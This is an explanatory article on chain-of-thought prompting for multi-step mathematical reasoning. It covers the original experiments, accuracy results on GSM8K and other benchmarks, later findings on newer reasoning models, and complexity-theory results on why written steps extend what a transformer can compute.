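# Chain-of-thought prompting and its limits in multi-step mathematical reasoning

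## Language models, prompts and written reasoning steps

Chain-of-thought prompting is a method for getting a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought" or "chain", before it gives its answer. The user puts a few worked examples before the question or adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". This changes the model's input without changing its parameters. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested it on arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles.

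Mathematics is a demanding test for chain-of-thought prompting. A school word problem needs a handful of steps in a fairly obvious order, but a proof may need dozens, all of which must be correct. At many points in a proof, several next steps are valid but only some lead to the goal. Systems that do well on hard mathematics today also use further training, search and checking programs, so their success does not show how much the prompt contributes by itself.

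### How a language model writes

A language model predicts how a text continues by assigning every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". In this example, which is limited to four candidates, "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

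To generate a response from these predictions, a program repeatedly picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model on the result. If the program picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The token at position *i* comes from the distribution P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), where the earlier tokens include both the user's text and everything the model has written so far. The model's earlier working is therefore input for the next token, just as the question is, and chain-of-thought prompting depends on this.

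Picking a token from the distribution is called decoding, and there are two basic ways to do it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Random sampling draws a token according to its probability. Over many draws, "all" comes up 44 percent of the time and "that" 8 percent, so two runs on one question can produce different chains and different answers.

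A setting called temperature adjusts how random the draw is. The network first computes a raw score *u* for each token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(*u*) by the sum of exp(*u*) over all tokens. Temperature τ divides each score before this step, so exp(*u*) becomes exp(*u*/τ). In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5, and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is nearly greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Jurafsky and Martin note that most applications sample because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Wei and colleagues nonetheless used greedy decoding, so each prompt produced a single chain.

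### Prompting with exemplars

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model to continue. The model has learned from many texts in which answers follow questions, so an answer is often a probable continuation of a question. The user can make the desired kind of answer more probable by putting solved examples, or exemplars, before the new question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguishes three settings by the number of examples. Few-shot prompting supplies as many as fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100 in that paper, although later work often uses fewer. One-shot prompting supplies one example, and zero-shot prompting supplies only an instruction in ordinary language.

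In all three settings, the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. The examples influence the output only as part of the text. Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model learns from them is lost when the conversation ends. In their view, the examples help mainly by showing the task and the form the answer should take, and less by supplying correct answers. Chain-of-thought prompting relies on this effect by changing the form of the answers shown in the examples.

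Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a cafeteria's apples. Here are their two prompts, slightly shortened, with one exemplar each.

| | Standard few-shot prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar: question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now? | The same |
| Exemplar: answer | The answer is 11. | Roger started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
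| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's output | The answer is 27. | It had 23 and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3. It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

The correct answer is 9. The inputs in the two columns differ only in the working in Roger's answer. Under the standard prompt, the model reproduces the short form it has seen and has to produce the number straight after reading the question. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, it reproduces the longer form. By the time it reaches the final number, its input already contains "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9", so it only has to copy the result of the last sum. The same loop writes the working and the answer, without a separate reasoning program.

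Each exemplar in such a prompt is defined as a triple of input, chain and output, in that order. Wei and colleagues preferred "chain of thought" to "solution" or "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after an answer, when they can no longer influence it. They wrote eight exemplars by hand, without tuning the wording, and used the same eight for every word-problem collection except a multiple-choice one, for which they took four exemplars from its training data.

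### An instruction in place of exemplars

Writing good exemplars takes work, and each new kind of task may need its own. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which uses no exemplars. The method uses one fixed sentence for every task and runs the model twice.

The first prompt consists of the question followed by the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step", which the model continues by writing a chain of reasoning. The second prompt contains the question, that opening, the whole chain and a phrase that introduces the final answer. For numerical problems the phrase is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and for multiple-choice questions it is a version that lists the option letters. The model completes the phrase, and a short program extracts the answer.

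The model needs a second run because no exemplar has shown it how to end its answer. When the exemplar about Roger ends in "The answer is 11", the model tends to end its answer about the apples the same way, and a program can find the number easily. Reasoning prompted only by an instruction may end in any form. Kojima and colleagues say their method takes less human effort per task but requires prompting the model twice.

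### Earlier work on written steps

Researchers trained models to write out their working well before anyone did it by prompting alone. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced a collection of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale, meaning an explanation in words and formulas that leads to the answer. The collection began with problems in the style of the GMAT and GRE admission tests, and paid online workers wrote new ones modelled on them. The paper's model learned to generate the rationale before choosing an option, whereas in most earlier work on explanations, a model produced a plausible explanation for a decision it had already made.

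Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, gave language models a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and finally 86. They did this because the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, applies a fixed number of layers for each token. A model that has to answer at once therefore gets no extra computation for a harder problem. Nye and colleagues mostly trained their models to write the working, but in some experiments they only put a few worked examples in the prompt, a method very close to chain-of-thought prompting.

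Nearly all later work relies on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Human writers composed the problems and wrote a solution to each in everyday language. Each solution takes two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 / 16 = 6. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors serious enough to spoil them. The difficulty lies in reading the story correctly and keeping several steps in order, since the problems require no proofs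 and no mathematics beyond early algebra.

Ordinary few-shot prompting did poorly on problems that need several steps, and large sets of good written solutions are expensive to produce. Wei and colleagues avoided that expense by putting the steps into a handful of exemplars in the prompt, which required no training.

### Prompted chains, trained chains and formal proofs

A page of step-by-step mathematics from a language model can have quite different origins, and the reader usually can't tell from the text alone.

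A prompted model writes out steps because the prompt elicits them. Without Roger's worked answer or the instruction to think step by step, a model from around 2022 will often give its answer directly. Any skill shown in the chain was already latent in the model's weights.

A trained chain is one that a model writes without being asked, because developers have changed its weights. They can do this by imitation, training the model to predict written solutions, as in the work of Nye and colleagues and of Cobbe and colleagues. They can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cycle in which the model samples several answers to each of many questions and the training program adjusts the weights towards the correct ones. The cycle then repeats, often over the same questions. Lambert names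 OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully. Models like these, which write long chains before answering, are called reasoning models. Jurafsky and Martin note that modern models now learn to write chains by default, so a person who types a bare arithmetic question into a current chatbot may well get a chain that isn't due to the wording of the prompt.

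This complicates comparisons across years. If a prompted model failed at some kind of deduction in a 2022 experiment, that is evidence about prompting and the models of that time, but it does not show that a model can't learn to write better chains. Similarly, a reasoning model's success can't simply be credited to chain-of-thought prompting, even though the output looks much the same.

A formal proof is a sequence of statements in an artificial language, where each statement is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier statements under exact rules. Because these rules leave no room for interpretation, a program can check every step; Lean is the best-known such checker in current AI work. A language model can write a formal proof token by token, as it does a chain of thought, but the guarantee that the proof is correct comes from the checker. A chain in English has no such rules,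 and the word "so" in "so 23 − 20 = 3" marks a step without showing that it is valid. In the apples problem, a program can confirm that 23 − 20 + 6 = 9, but no checker can confirm that this equation is the right reading of the cafeteria story, because that is a question about English.

### Right answers and correct proofs

Most tests of mathematical ability in language models measure final-answer accuracy, the share of problems for which the model's final answer is correct. This is easy to compute because a program only has to compare two numbers. Kojima and colleagues, for instance, keep the first number in the model's concluding text. If that text is "probably 375 and 376", the recorded answer is 375, and the reasoning steps before it don't affect the score.

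Proof correctness is a stricter standard than final-answer correctness because it requires every step that the conclusion needs to be valid. Suppose a model solves the apple problem by writing "23 + 6 = 28, and 28 − 20 = 9". Both equations are false, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. A blind guess on a question with five options is also right one time in five. When Cobbe and colleagues labelled sampled solutions by their final answers, they had to count some solutions with flawed reasoning as correct. Reinforcement learning can also reward flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. In Lambert's example, a model adds up the primes below 20, and the reward depends only on whether the number it puts in a box at the end is 77.

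Much of mathematics has no numerical answer to compare. Suppose a model is asked whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even. If it tries 3 + 5 and 7 + 9 and then says yes, its verdict is correct, but a coin toss would be correct half the time, and the model has proved nothing about the infinitely many other pairs. A proof justifies the same verdict for every pair by writing the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 and showing that their sum, 2(m + n + 1), is even for any whole numbers m and n.

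Valid steps can also fail to produce a correct answer or a proof. A model may reason correctly about the apples up to 3 + 6 = 9 and then miscopy the result as 6, which scores zero on final-answer accuracy although only the last line is wrong. Or it may write a series of valid statements about odd numbers that never reach the claim, so the attempt doesn't prove it.

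## How much written steps raise accuracy, and on which problems

In 2022, prompting for written steps roughly tripled the share of GSM8K problems that the best language models could solve. The same prompts helped small models little and made almost no difference on one-step sums. These results don't describe newer models, which write out steps unprompted, but they are still the clearest evidence of how much a prompt alone can improve accuracy.

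### The measurements of 2022

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models. They used several sizes of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, from 350 million to 540 billion parameters, and one size each of UL2 (20 billion) and Codex, a model for writing program code. The word problems came from GSM8K and four other collections: SVAMP and ASDiv, which contain short problems with varied structures; AQuA, the 2017 collection of multiple-choice algebra problems; and MAWPS, which has four parts that range from one-step sums to problems with several steps. They tested each model with both standard prompts (answers only) and chain-of-thought prompts. Here is the final-answer accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for some of the models.

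| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The previous record, 55 percent, was set by a GPT-3 model trained on GSM8K problems and paired with a verifier, a second model that judges candidate solutions. PaLM beat that record with eight worked examples and no extra training, but it was also three times as large as GPT-3.

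Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought help only models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Chains lowered the GSM8K score of every model under 10 billion. These models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and some never reached an answer that a program could extract. The 100 billion threshold is approximate, since chains tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM but raised that of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA by only eight points. Size may also be a proxy for other factors, such as the amount of computation used in training.

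The gain also depended on how many steps a problem required. In SingleOp, the easiest part of MAWPS, a typical question asks how many bottle caps are in a box after 7 are added to the 7 already there. PaLM 540B scored 94.1 percent on these problems with or without chains of thought, and the largest GPT-3 fell from 90.9 to 88.8 percent with them. On MultiArith, the part with multi-step problems, PaLM rose from 42.2 to 94.7 percent. Some of this contrast arises because PaLM had little room to improve on SingleOp. That doesn't explain all of it, because LaMDA 137B had room to improve on both parts, yet it rose only from 73.2 to 76.2 percent on SingleOp, compared with 7.6 to 44.9 percent on MultiArith.

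Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without exemplars, raised a large GPT-3 model's accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith. On GSM8K, the instruction worked about as well as two exemplars with written steps (41.3 percent), but not as well as eight (48.7 percent). *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for a better instruction. The search produced a longer version ending "to be sure we have the right answer", which raised GSM8K accuracy slightly, to 43.0 percent.

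Some of the apparent gains in these experiments came from the scoring. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues' instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent, but 12.7 percent is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they asked for the answer with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without steps and 52.3 percent with them. On GSM8K, steps still helped with the plainer phrase, raising accuracy from 12.5 to 40.5 percent.

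### Three altered prompts

Chains might raise scores because the model writes down an equation, because it produces a longer output, or because it recalls relevant knowledge from training. Wei and colleagues rewrote their exemplars to test each explanation separately. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K, where it scored 6.5 percent with plain answers and 14.3 percent with chains. PaLM 540B showed a similar pattern.

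In the "equation only" version, the model wrote just one equation before its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4 percent, so having an equation to evaluate doesn't explain the gain there. The hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 percent more in the next 20. With only an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain, it first calculated the second period as 4 × 1.25 = 5, then added the two periods to get the correct total, 9. Equations did help on simpler problems. Accuracy on MAWPS as a whole was 43.2 percent with plain answers, 50.1 percent with equations and 57.9 percent with chains.

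Another version replaced the chain with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. The model produced more tokens before its answer, but they carried no content, and accuracy stayed at 6.4 percent. This suggests that length alone does not explain the gain from written steps, at least for a model not trained to use such filler tokens.

The last version put the chain of thought after the answer, and accuracy was 6.1 percent, so the steps help only if they come before the answer. If worked examples helped mainly by calling up relevant knowledge, they should have helped in this order too.

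### Reading the chains by hand

Wei and colleagues read 100 of LaMDA 137B's GSM8K solutions to see whether the steps were sound. They chose 50 at random from those with right answers and 50 from those with wrong answers.

Nearly all 50 right answers followed from sound reasoning. The paper's main text reports two that were right by luck, while its appendix reports one. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. The model calculated 12 swimmers and 12 in the cave, then answered 12 without working out the remainder, which is also 12. Wei and colleagues warn that such luck is much more common with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. LaMDA solved only about one GSM8K problem in seven, so the 50 right answers probably came from the easier problems.

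Of the 50 wrong solutions, 8 percent needed only a corrected calculation, 16 percent had a wrong number in an equation, and 22 percent lacked one step. The other 54 percent needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood the question. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. The model subtracted 30 from 110 and reported 80 silver coins, but she has 70 gold and 40 silver. Better arithmetic would not have fixed this mistake. PaLM 540B's GSM8K score rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 percent when Wei and colleagues had a program recompute every equation in its chains.

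### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

Wei and colleagues also had two more people write chains for the same exemplars. LaMDA's GSM8K score ranged from 14.3 to 17.6 percent across the three writers and was 11.1 percent with a deliberately terse version, so no particular style was essential. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote exemplars whose reasoning was wrong.

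In one of the original exemplars, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and together they ate 35. The valid chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain starts with the sister having 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the question, to get 39. Wang and colleagues rewrote all the exemplars with invalid chains like this one and tested a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on 800 GSM8K problems.

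| Exemplars | Accuracy on GSM8K, percent |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid chains | 48.5 |
| Invalid chains | 39.5 |
| Chains with their parts in shuffled order | 23.1 |
| Chains unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Exemplars with invalid reasoning kept nearly three quarters of the gain that valid ones gave over plain answers. With them, the model still almost always reached its right answers through valid steps, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as under the valid prompt. Relevance mattered far more than validity. In the unrelated exemplars, the question about Leah's chocolates came with working about how long Patricia's hair needed to grow, using different numbers. The model then tended to write chains that didn't address its own question, and Wang and colleagues found this in 15 of the 20 they inspected.

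Wang and colleagues infer that exemplars mostly show the model what form its output should take, starting from the facts in the question and proceeding in order to an answer, and that the ability to carry out the steps comes from earlier training. But the invalid exemplars still ended in correct answers, the nine-point drop in accuracy is a real loss, and the problems were of a kind the model could already solve. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on these kinds of task with written chains, was barely affected by any of the changes. Exemplars might still be able to teach a new way of reasoning, but success on GSM8K is poor evidence that they can, and a model that can't find a proof may not learn how from eight examples.

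### Mathematics, symbols and everything else

Chain-of-thought prompting soon became a standard technique for questions of every kind. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds it helps with. They screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared written steps with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks combined, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with written steps and 56.1 percent without them.

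In their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions, Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, while questions about common sense and reading comprehension showed almost no gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, as much as 95 percent of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports that writing out steps lowered accuracy on tasks such as recognising images and learning statistical patterns, where people also do worse if they reason in words.

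To find out why chain-of-thought prompting helps with mathematics, Sprague and colleagues separated translating a problem into a program from computing the answer. The model first wrote a short Python program for each problem. In one GSM8K problem, for example, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20 percent, so the program would divide 48 by 1.2. The model then either stated the result immediately or worked through the program step by step. In another condition, a Python interpreter ran the program.

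For many models and datasets, having the program brought only a small part of the gain if the model then had to answer immediately. Working through the program step by step brought much more, and running it in an interpreter usually brought the most. On this evidence, most of the benefit of a chain comes from carrying out a calculation and keeping track of the intermediate results. Sprague and colleagues use "planning" to mean translating a question into formal terms, whereas proof planning means choosing a valid next step that leads to the goal. Their experiments include almost no tasks that need long plans, so the gains they report for mathematics can't be assumed to carry over to proofs.

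The comparison also gives chain-of-thought prompting an advantage, because writing out the steps takes more computation than answering directly. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts.

### Newer models and the step-by-step request

In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking newer models to think step by step still improved their accuracy. They tested each model 25 times on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

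Among models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" beat an instruction to answer directly by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4 points, too little to rule out chance. The replies took between 35 and 600 percent longer and could be less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions a model got right in all 25 attempts, and by that measure Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, because it sometimes failed questions that it had always answered correctly without the step-by-step instruction. The advantage also shrinks against a fairer baseline, a prompt that doesn't forbid reasoning, because many of the models then wrote some anyway.

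Reasoning models gained little from chain-of-thought prompts, even compared with prompts to answer directly. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, lowered them by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made replies 20 to 80 percent longer. The questions were about science, so the results are only indirect evidence about mathematics.

On GSM8K, the phrase "Let's think step by step" now makes almost no difference to many models, though it quadrupled a GPT-3 model's score in 2022. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 86.8 percent without the phrase and 87.0 with it. GPT-4o rose from 88.6 to 89.1, and GPT-4.1-mini fell from 89.2 to 87.0. On AQuA, GPT-4.1 fell from 80.3 to 67.7, but the scoring there is doubtful. Gemma 3, which solved 86 percent of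 GSM8K, scored only 21 percent on AQuA's five-option questions, about what guessing would give. A scoring program that recorded the wrong answer letter would explain this better than a failure at algebra.

Worked exemplars have held up less well than the phrase "Let's think step by step." *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) traced much of their apparent benefit to a scoring fault. Common test programs took the last number in a response as the answer, but the models had been told to put their answer in a box. Exemplars led the models to end their responses in the form the programs expected. With the scoring corrected, exemplars no longer improved the stronger models' results on GSM8K or MATH. Qwen2.5-72B did about as well when "XXX" replaced half the tokens in its exemplars. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from intact exemplars.

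Exemplars now lower the accuracy of some models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, solved 83.8 percent of GSM8K when given only the question and at most 74.2 percent with human-written exemplars. With exemplars drawn from its own correct solutions it reached 83.6 percent, which suggests that the harm comes from imitating an unfamiliar style. The step-by-step phrase still raised Mathstral's score slightly, to 86.1 percent, and raised that of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3 to 81.4 percent. This 14-point gain at 8 billion parameters also shows that written steps can help models far below the old threshold of 100 billion, and that a model's training matters more than its size.

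Reasoning models let researchers measure the benefit of a chain of thought separately from the benefit of asking for one. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave MATH problems to four reasoning models with and without the words "think step-by-step". For three of the models, they also forced the reasoning part of the output to be empty. Accuracy is in percent.

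| Model | Reasoning suppressed | Normal | Normal, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.4 | 91.6 |

Writing a chain of thought raises GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 55 points, but asking the model for one adds nothing. The smallest model lost no accuracy when its reasoning was suppressed, perhaps because it could still write steps in its answer. Ma and Hewitt conclude that asking for a chain of thought doesn't help with mathematics, although GPT-5.2's gain of 1.2 points was statistically significant. They suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics has already taught these models to reason well in that subject, so a prompt can add little. On trivia and other factual questions, asking for a chain of thought improved recall by an average of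 0.8 points.

More detailed instructions may improve the written reasoning more than the decisions that follow from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well nine models could plan experiments to distinguish between competing explanations. An explicit four-step procedure raised all nine models' scores for predictive reasoning. The experiments the models proposed changed less, and some improved while others got worse.

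## Why written steps let a transformer compute more

Some reasoning models are much less accurate in mathematics when they have to answer without a chain of thought. A possible explanation is that a transformer applies a fixed number of layers for each token, the limit that led Nye and colleagues to the scratchpad. Theorists have worked out which problems a transformer cannot solve under this limit and how many written steps it needs to solve them, though some of their proofs rely on an unproved conjecture.

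### A fixed number of layers for each token

A transformer treats its input as a row of positions, one for each token, and sends every position through the same stack of layers. In each layer, the model does a small calculation for each position, using the previous layer's output for that position and the ones before it. A model with 50 layers can therefore do 50 rounds of calculation, one after another, before it produces the next token. A longer question adds positions, which are processed in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds.

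Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes part of the next input, so the first layer can use a result that took all 50 layers to compute. Over 100 written tokens, a calculation can run through about 5,000 layers in sequence. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the transformer's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

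Models also do some multi-step reasoning within their layers, without writing the steps down. Asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model tends to identify the singer in its early layers and look up the mother in later ones. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models failed such questions because they identified the singer at too late a layer. Researchers repaired some of these failures by copying the result from a late layer back into an early one. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), this corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers. A written step similarly makes a result available to the early layers, but does so through the text.

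### Rearranging five objects

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and a model reads a list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction gives the current position of the cup that should go first, then of the cup that should go second, and so on. For example, "2 3 1 4 5" moves the second cup to first place, the third to second and the first to third.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
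|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | C B D E A |

A model that writes down each row needs only the latest row and one instruction to produce the next row. A list of a thousand instructions takes a thousand steps, each no harder than the first.

A model that has to give the final row immediately can save time by merging neighbouring instructions. For example, the first two in the table have the same effect as the single instruction "2 3 4 5 1". Merging all the pairs in parallel halves the list, so 8 instructions take 3 rounds, 1,000 take 10 and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, whereas the number of layers is fixed. Some tasks have a faster shortcut, such as adding a long list of digits and giving the remainder after division by 7. A model can do this by counting how often each digit occurs,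 because the order doesn't matter. Order does matter for the cups, and five is the smallest number of objects for which nobody knows a shortcut that works in a fixed number of rounds.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Models without a chain mostly stayed around 20 percent accuracy, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the intermediate rows solved it well. A chain also gives a model more to learn from during training, so Li and colleagues trained another set of models to predict the same rows without being able to read them back. These models still failed at most lengths, which suggests the benefit came from reading the rows back.

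### Circuits and complexity classes

Complexity theory makes the idea of "rounds" precise with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long a calculation takes with unlimited parallel processing. A circuit has "polynomial" size if its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

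| Class | What can solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two long numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Parity: whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s |
| NC¹ | Polynomial-size circuits with at most two inputs per gate and depth proportional to log n | The five cups |
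| P | An ordinary step-by-step computer in polynomial time | Computing the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Parity lies outside AC⁰, so AC⁰ and TC⁰ are provably different. TC⁰ is widely believed to differ from NC¹ too, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was still unproved in early 2025. The cups matter because Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

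*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. These results depend on how precisely the model stores its numbers. Most theorists allow "log precision", where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, just enough to record a position in the input. Li and colleagues proved that with a constant number of bits, a transformer without a chain can solve only problems in AC⁰. They also found that earlier proofs for log precision had a gap, because they assumed that sums are computed exactly and rounded once at the end, while real hardware rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues proved the TC⁰ limit with rounding after every addition for fixed-point numbers, but left the floating-point case open.

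### What a chain adds

Feng and colleagues studied two tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations. They did all arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every number fits in one token. Assuming log precision and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, they proved that for either task, any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows only polynomially with problem size, there is a problem size at which no transformer within those limits can answer every case correctly without written steps.

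A small transformer can do arithmetic and solve systems of equations if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues constructed one with five layers for arithmetic and another with four for equations, both with a width that doesn't depend on the length of the problem. The arithmetic model carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest of the expression. For example, working modulo 11, it would turn 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 into 2 × 7 − 5, then 3 − 5, then 9. The equation model uses Gaussian elimination, removing one variable at a time from all but one of the equations.

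*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write.

| Written steps, for input length n | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the five cups |
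| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Researchers found no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of written steps helps. A quadratic number of steps is enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network.

The positive results come from making the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one machine step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. The transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks back to the last token written at that position to find the symbol there. The construction assumes log precision, small changes to the usual masking and normalisation, and an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest. The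 upper limits in the table do not depend on the idealised attention or on the changes to masking and normalisation.

A computer can check a formal proof in polynomial time, so a transformer with a polynomial-length chain can in principle check one too. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete in general, and nobody knows whether NP-complete problems belong to P, the class of problems such a transformer can solve. Written steps therefore don't guarantee an efficient way to find proofs.

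Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, even with a constant number of bits per number and a width proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. For example, to compute "the second input AND NOT the first" on inputs 0 and 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate, then reads it back and writes 1 for the AND gate. The weights that encode positions store the description of the circuit, and each input length may need a different transformer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a single model can work at every length.

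Chains also add power in this low-precision setting, and the proof doesn't rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Parity is outside AC⁰, so a constant-precision transformer can't compute it directly for long inputs, but it can with a chain of length proportional to n. A chain of log n steps wouldn't help, because a shallow circuit could check all the possible chains of that length in parallel. If someone proved that TC⁰ equals NC¹, Feng and colleagues' impossibility results would lose their support, but this separation and all the constructions would still hold.

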